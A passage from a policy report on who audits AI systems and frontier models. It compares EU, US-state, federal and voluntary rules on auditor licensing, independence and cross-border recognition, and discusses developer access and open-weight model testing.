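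| Public result | Opinion on each duty | Table of selection rates | Opinion, often on selected figures |
| Main auditors | Three of the Big Four | Specialists | Accountants or certifiers, depending on the country |

Client size fits the pattern best. The largest companies mostly hired accounting networks, while Wikimedia, a charity, hired a specialist. But size is hard to separate from existing relationships with auditors, because nearly every large company already has a Big Four auditor. The platforms might have hired EY because it already had staff working in their offices.

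The scope of the work matters too, because an auditor checking dozens of duties needs a big team to collect documents and interview staff in many departments. A ten-person specialist firm could do the New York calculation but would struggle to audit YouTube. Still, FTI, which isn't one of the Big Four, managed a 350-page report on X, the longest of the first round.

Liability seems to affect what the large firms will sign more than whether they take the job. They accepted the platform audits but excluded algorithms and withheld opinions on duties under investigation. A smaller specialist has less to lose and may be willing to say more, but it may be unable to pay if a client or investor sues.

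The need for speed explains less about who was hired than one might expect. Platforms had about 16 months from the first DSA designations to the first audit deadline, and New York employers had about 19 months from the law's passage to its enforcement. FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), on X, was the longest report of the first round and is dated 27 August 2024, about 16 months after X's designation in April 2023. Speed could matter more for AI developers that have promised the White House they will hire auditors within weeks.

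Three cases can't show which of these factors is decisive. They come mostly from rich economies, the New York market has no complete record, and 13 owners made all the choices in the first round of platform audits. None of the three required anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so a network winning YouTube's audit is poor evidence that it would replace METR or SecureBio. The cases are more relevant to audits of deployed systems and of companies' procedures, where the clients and the work are similar.

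The coming audit of ChatGPT will be a closer test. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to hire an auditor under the DSA. It could use its financial auditor, as many other American companies did, or choose a specialist that can test the model. If the auditor excludes algorithms, as EY did for YouTube, the audit won't cover the model that writes nearly everything a ChatGPT user reads.

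## Licences, cross-border recognition and access to models

Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI can choose almost any independent firm to audit ChatGPT, because no public body approves auditors in advance. Newer AI laws set more conditions. The American ones do not reserve the work for American firms, but their conditions on competence, security and access could exclude most foreign evaluators.

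### California's registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). From January 2029, the stricter law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to assess the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. A voluntary test for biological risk would probably not be covered.

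Registering is mostly paperwork. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to supply its contact details, any certifications it holds and a description of its methods. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam, have a minimum amount of experience or be based in a particular place. Its staff must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the job, so a small firm can bring in specialists for any skills it lacks.

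The independence rules are more detailed. An auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't audit its own work. Anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months can't work on the audit. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

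California-licensed accounting firms automatically satisfy the law's independence and competence tests if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards cover both, but the profession wrote them for accountants, and a firm could meet them with much less AI expertise than METR has. If the state finds that an accountant broke the law, the accountancy board investigates. A Kenyan accounting firm with no right to practise in California could register only under the ordinary rules.

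Small auditors may find the fee a bigger obstacle than the tests. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency responsible estimated an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 100 auditors shared the whole cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. With 1,000 auditors, each would pay $5,000 to $10,000. The state could also subsidise them.

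California's other law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state must publish its criteria by January 2028. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an applicant has "sufficient technical expertise" and is free from the control of the company it assesses. Universities and charities can apply. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies, so some of the companies being assessed will help decide who is qualified to assess them.

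Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the final law gives them less reason to than earlier versions did. The first version would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits, and a later one would have given them a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the law as passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case.

### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

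Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, with annual audits starting a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

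The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require auditors to have a licence. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. An auditor and the company it audits can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The large accounting networks could meet this competence test by hiring a few specialists, and the work suits them. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and the law's other requirements, but doesn't have to test the model.

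The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar audit nationwide, though again the auditor would not need a licence. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

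To get a licence, an evaluator would submit its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications and the names of any subcontractors. A Commerce Department official would have to find every part of the plan adequate and conclude that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Illinois requires an auditor to be independent only of its client. A strict reading of the federal test could exclude the Big Four, which audit or advise many AI companies, and specialists that get most of their income from developers. Regulations would have to specify how strict the test is.

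An IVO would lose its licence if a developer whose models it had verified failed to control the risk well enough. It could keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer didn't carry out. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would remove one of the liability worries that EY described to the Financial Times, and leave the threat of losing the licence as the IVO's main reason to be careful.

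The official could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, but researchers there rechecked a fixed share of readings, while the American official would not have to order any new assessments.

The bill could create a very small market at first. Developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If no others qualified in that year, every large developer would need the same evaluator. The bill's drafters seem to have foreseen this risk, because the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

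### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours from the end of its assessment to tell the government.

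Safety advocates mostly attacked the draft's limits on the government's power to block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then promised revisions, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws. If these included Illinois's audit rule, a developer would have to follow only the federal audit rule.

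The September 2026 White House accord has the loosest terms because it defines neither qualifications nor independence. Under the December pledge that followed, a company could hire METR, EY or a new consultancy with no track record.

| Rule | Status | Permission to work | Independence | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registry due by January 2029 | Registration | No interest that would impair objectivity | The team has the necessary skills between them |
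| California SB 813 | Law, criteria due by January 2028 | Optional designation | Free from the client's control | "Sufficient technical expertise" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from January 2028 | None | No financial interest either way | Experience with frontier safety experts |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill | None | As in Illinois | As in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Bill | Federal licence | Independent of the AI industry | Government approves methods and staff |
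| White House accord | Voluntary | None | Undefined | Undefined |

### Could a firm in Nairobi qualify?

None of these texts restricts evaluators by nationality. A Kenyan firm could register in California, and under the FRONTIER Act it could apply for a licence or work for a licensed IVO as a subcontractor. Subcontracting looks most realistic, because the IVO would remain responsible for the report and might need someone who can test for fraud in Kiswahili. The subcontractor would have to meet the same standards as the IVO for its share of the work.

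Developers' security rules may be harder to satisfy. In Illinois, and in the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but a team from Nairobi would need visas, flights and weeks in California to do work that a competitor in San Francisco could do locally.

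The American rules also do little to help an evaluator that has already done the work for another government. Illinois accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own. California's SB 813 directs the state to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which might include foreign reports, but the law doesn't mention foreign regulators.

Recognition in the other direction is easier, because Kenya could accept an American IVO's reports without a treaty. But under the FRONTIER Act, only American officials would have a right to the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. Kenya's regulator would get the same redacted version as the public.

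### The EU's assessment bodies

The EU is stricter about location. Under its AI Act, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must be established under the law of a member state. A body elsewhere can do the work only if its country has a relevant agreement with the EU and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. The EU already has agreements on product testing with countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, but they were written for products such as radio equipment.

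Large certifiers can get round this by opening a subsidiary. Before Brexit ended British bodies' EU status, BSI moved its EU medical-device work to a Dutch subsidiary. A small laboratory in Accra could hardly afford to do the same. Turkey's customs union with the EU also lets Turkish bodies assess many kinds of product, but few developing economies have such close ties.

The AI Act creates limited work for these bodies because companies that make AI for hiring, lending, education or welfare can check their own compliance. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. So Galdon Clavell's hospital audits have a counterpart in European law, but an audit of a European welfare score might not.

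The EU has postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In early 2026 the European Commission's public database of notified bodies appeared to list none for the AI Act. Companies had little reason to hire one so early, and the technical standards these bodies would apply weren't finished.

Frontier models have separate rules. The EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to use qualified outside evaluators for models that may pose the most serious risks. They are exempt if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so a shortage of evaluators could become an excuse for skipping outside evaluation.

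### How countries check each other's financial auditors

Financial regulators have spent more than 20 years working out when to trust a foreign audit. The United States inspects the auditors. A foreign firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and let the board examine its files. The board inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors often work alongside the local regulator.

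China refused these inspections for more than a decade. It argued that audit papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspectors would infringe its sovereignty. In 2020, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted to inventing sales, Congress passed a law to stop trading in a company's shares if the inspectors couldn't check its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

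In August 2022 the United States and China agreed that American inspectors could choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete audit papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong going through the files of KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they reviewed and three of the four PwC audits. Investors had relied on such audits for years without any American inspector seeing the evidence behind them.

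The EU depends more on other countries' regulators. If the Commission decides that a country's system for overseeing auditors is equivalent to the EU's, member states can exempt that country's auditors from most registration and inspection, provided the country does the same for theirs. The Commission's first full list, in 2011, had ten countries, including China and South Africa. In 2013 it added others, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. So a developing economy can win recognition for its auditors if it builds a credible inspector. But the EU listed China when American inspectors still couldn't see a Chinese firm's files, so an equivalence decision doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the auditors' work.

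AI evaluation could follow either model, but it isn't ready for the second, because hardly any country has an inspector of AI evaluators that another country could judge equivalent to its own. The American model only works for a country that can withhold something others want. China gave way because its companies wanted to keep their American investors. The EU could probably make an American evaluator open its files by refusing to accept its reports, but a small country that tried this might get no reports.

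### Mutual recognition of accreditation

Management certification already has a system for cross-border recognition. National accreditation bodies examine one another, and those that pass sign an agreement to treat each other's work as equivalent. Two worldwide groups ran these agreements until January 2026, when they merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation. If Kenya's accreditation body has passed for quality management, for example, a Kenyan certifier it accredits can issue an ISO 9001 certificate that other members will treat like a German one.

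This system can also cover the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers that audit against it. But accreditation bodies assess each other for particular fields and standards, so a body that the others trust for quality management isn't automatically trusted for AI. A Kenyan certifier that wants to sell AI certificates to exporters should first check whether its accreditor's recognition covers ISO/IEC 42001.

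The agreements also leave governments and customers free to refuse a certificate, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act. Laboratories have a similar arrangement for accredited test methods, but it would be of little use for frontier testing because there are hardly any agreed methods for an accreditor to check.

### Who gets inside the developers

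An evaluator can have every licence it needs and still lack access to the model. By September 2026, frontier AI companies were calling for outside organisations to evaluate them from the inside, as the AI Evaluator Forum noted in its open letter. The Forum wants these embedded evaluators to examine the companies' training, oversight and safeguards as well as their models, and to investigate any serious harm a system causes. An outsider who can only ask a model questions would learn little about how the company trains or oversees it.

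Besides the conditions on ownership and payment, the letter asks developers to give embedded evaluators access "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees", which would include internal systems, offices and private conversations with staff. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants each developer to host several evaluators, protect them from retaliatory lawsuits, and ensure that their funding continues even if they write a critical report.

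Under the letter's terms, developers could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. These exceptions are broad enough that a developer might use them to withhold the most informative evidence.

Embedded evaluation would probably favour established groups. A developer will be reluctant to give many strangers the same access as its most trusted employees, and the evaluators may have to work in its offices. The Forum names the American groups METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1, a standard for the terms of outside evaluations.

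The new laws would turn some access into a right. In Illinois, auditors will be entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, and the FRONTIER Act would extend this to staff and systems. But only evaluators hired by the developer would have these rights. A university group investigating on its own would still depend on the developer's goodwill, even to use a public chatbot, because the developer can close the account of someone who keeps asking for dangerous answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services in China.

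### What open-weight models allow

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its maker can't cut off a critic's access. Other teams can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. An evaluator can also run the same test thousands of times, study the model's internal workings, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. With closed models, only a few chosen evaluators can do these three things.

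A funded team can afford to run even a very large model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1.13 terabytes, just enough to run it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $4,000 a week. Retraining the model takes more hardware, though evaluators can lower the cost by adjusting only a small part of the model.

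This makes open-weight models the best way for a team in India, Brazil or Kenya to start frontier testing. By testing these models, the team can build the public record that an unknown evaluator needs before a developer will share a closed model or a regulator will grant a licence. It can also test what matters locally. If a ministry plans to build a service on a Chinese open-weight model, for example, a local team could examine the model without asking anyone in China for permission.

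However, open weights don't come with the full training data, the developer's internal records or the filters that a company may put around its own hosted version. The evaluator also sees the model only after release, when the developer can no longer recall it. After an unfavourable report, a ministry might decide not to use the model, but others still can. And since the strongest models are closed, tests of open-weight models can miss dangers that have so far appeared only in closed ones.

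### Strict licensing or open entry?

A strict licence makes most sense when customers can't judge an evaluator's work and a mistake could be catastrophic. Both are true of frontier testing. But the licensing official has to be able to judge the work, and the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. An official who isn't sure which methods work may prefer the ones that well-known evaluators already use, which would make it harder for a newcomer with a better method to get a licence.

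Licensing also adds to fixed costs. In the earlier example, six developers each paid $10 million a year, and the market had room for two evaluators with fixed costs of $10 million each. If a licence doubled those costs, the same rule would leave room for only one. Developers would then have no choice of evaluator, and the government would find it hard to revoke that firm's licence because no other evaluator would be left.

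But a licence can also help small firms, because government approval gives an unknown evaluator some of the credibility that a well-known firm already has. This works only if the licensing test measures skill. A rule requiring ten years of experience would favour firms that are already large, and no firm has been testing frontier models for that long.

In New York, anyone independent can do a bias audit, and this open entry has produced a varied group of specialists. But companies may look for the most lenient auditor, as industrial plants did in Gujarat. Licensing alone doesn't prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors all had state certificates.

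Strict licensing makes the most sense for reports that could decide whether a developer releases a frontier model, and only if the regulator also has some of the tests repeated. For audits of deployed systems, registration and rechecks would probably do more good, because these audits are easier to repeat and a demanding licence could exclude the local teams who understand the records best. If a developing economy copied the FRONTIER Act's licence for audits of AI systems in its own hospitals and welfare offices, only foreign firms might qualify.

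Regulators could also license new evaluators in stages. An evaluator might start with a licence to test for a single hazard or in a single language, and an established group could repeat some of its first tests. If the results matched, the regulator could widen the licence even if the evaluator was not yet well known.
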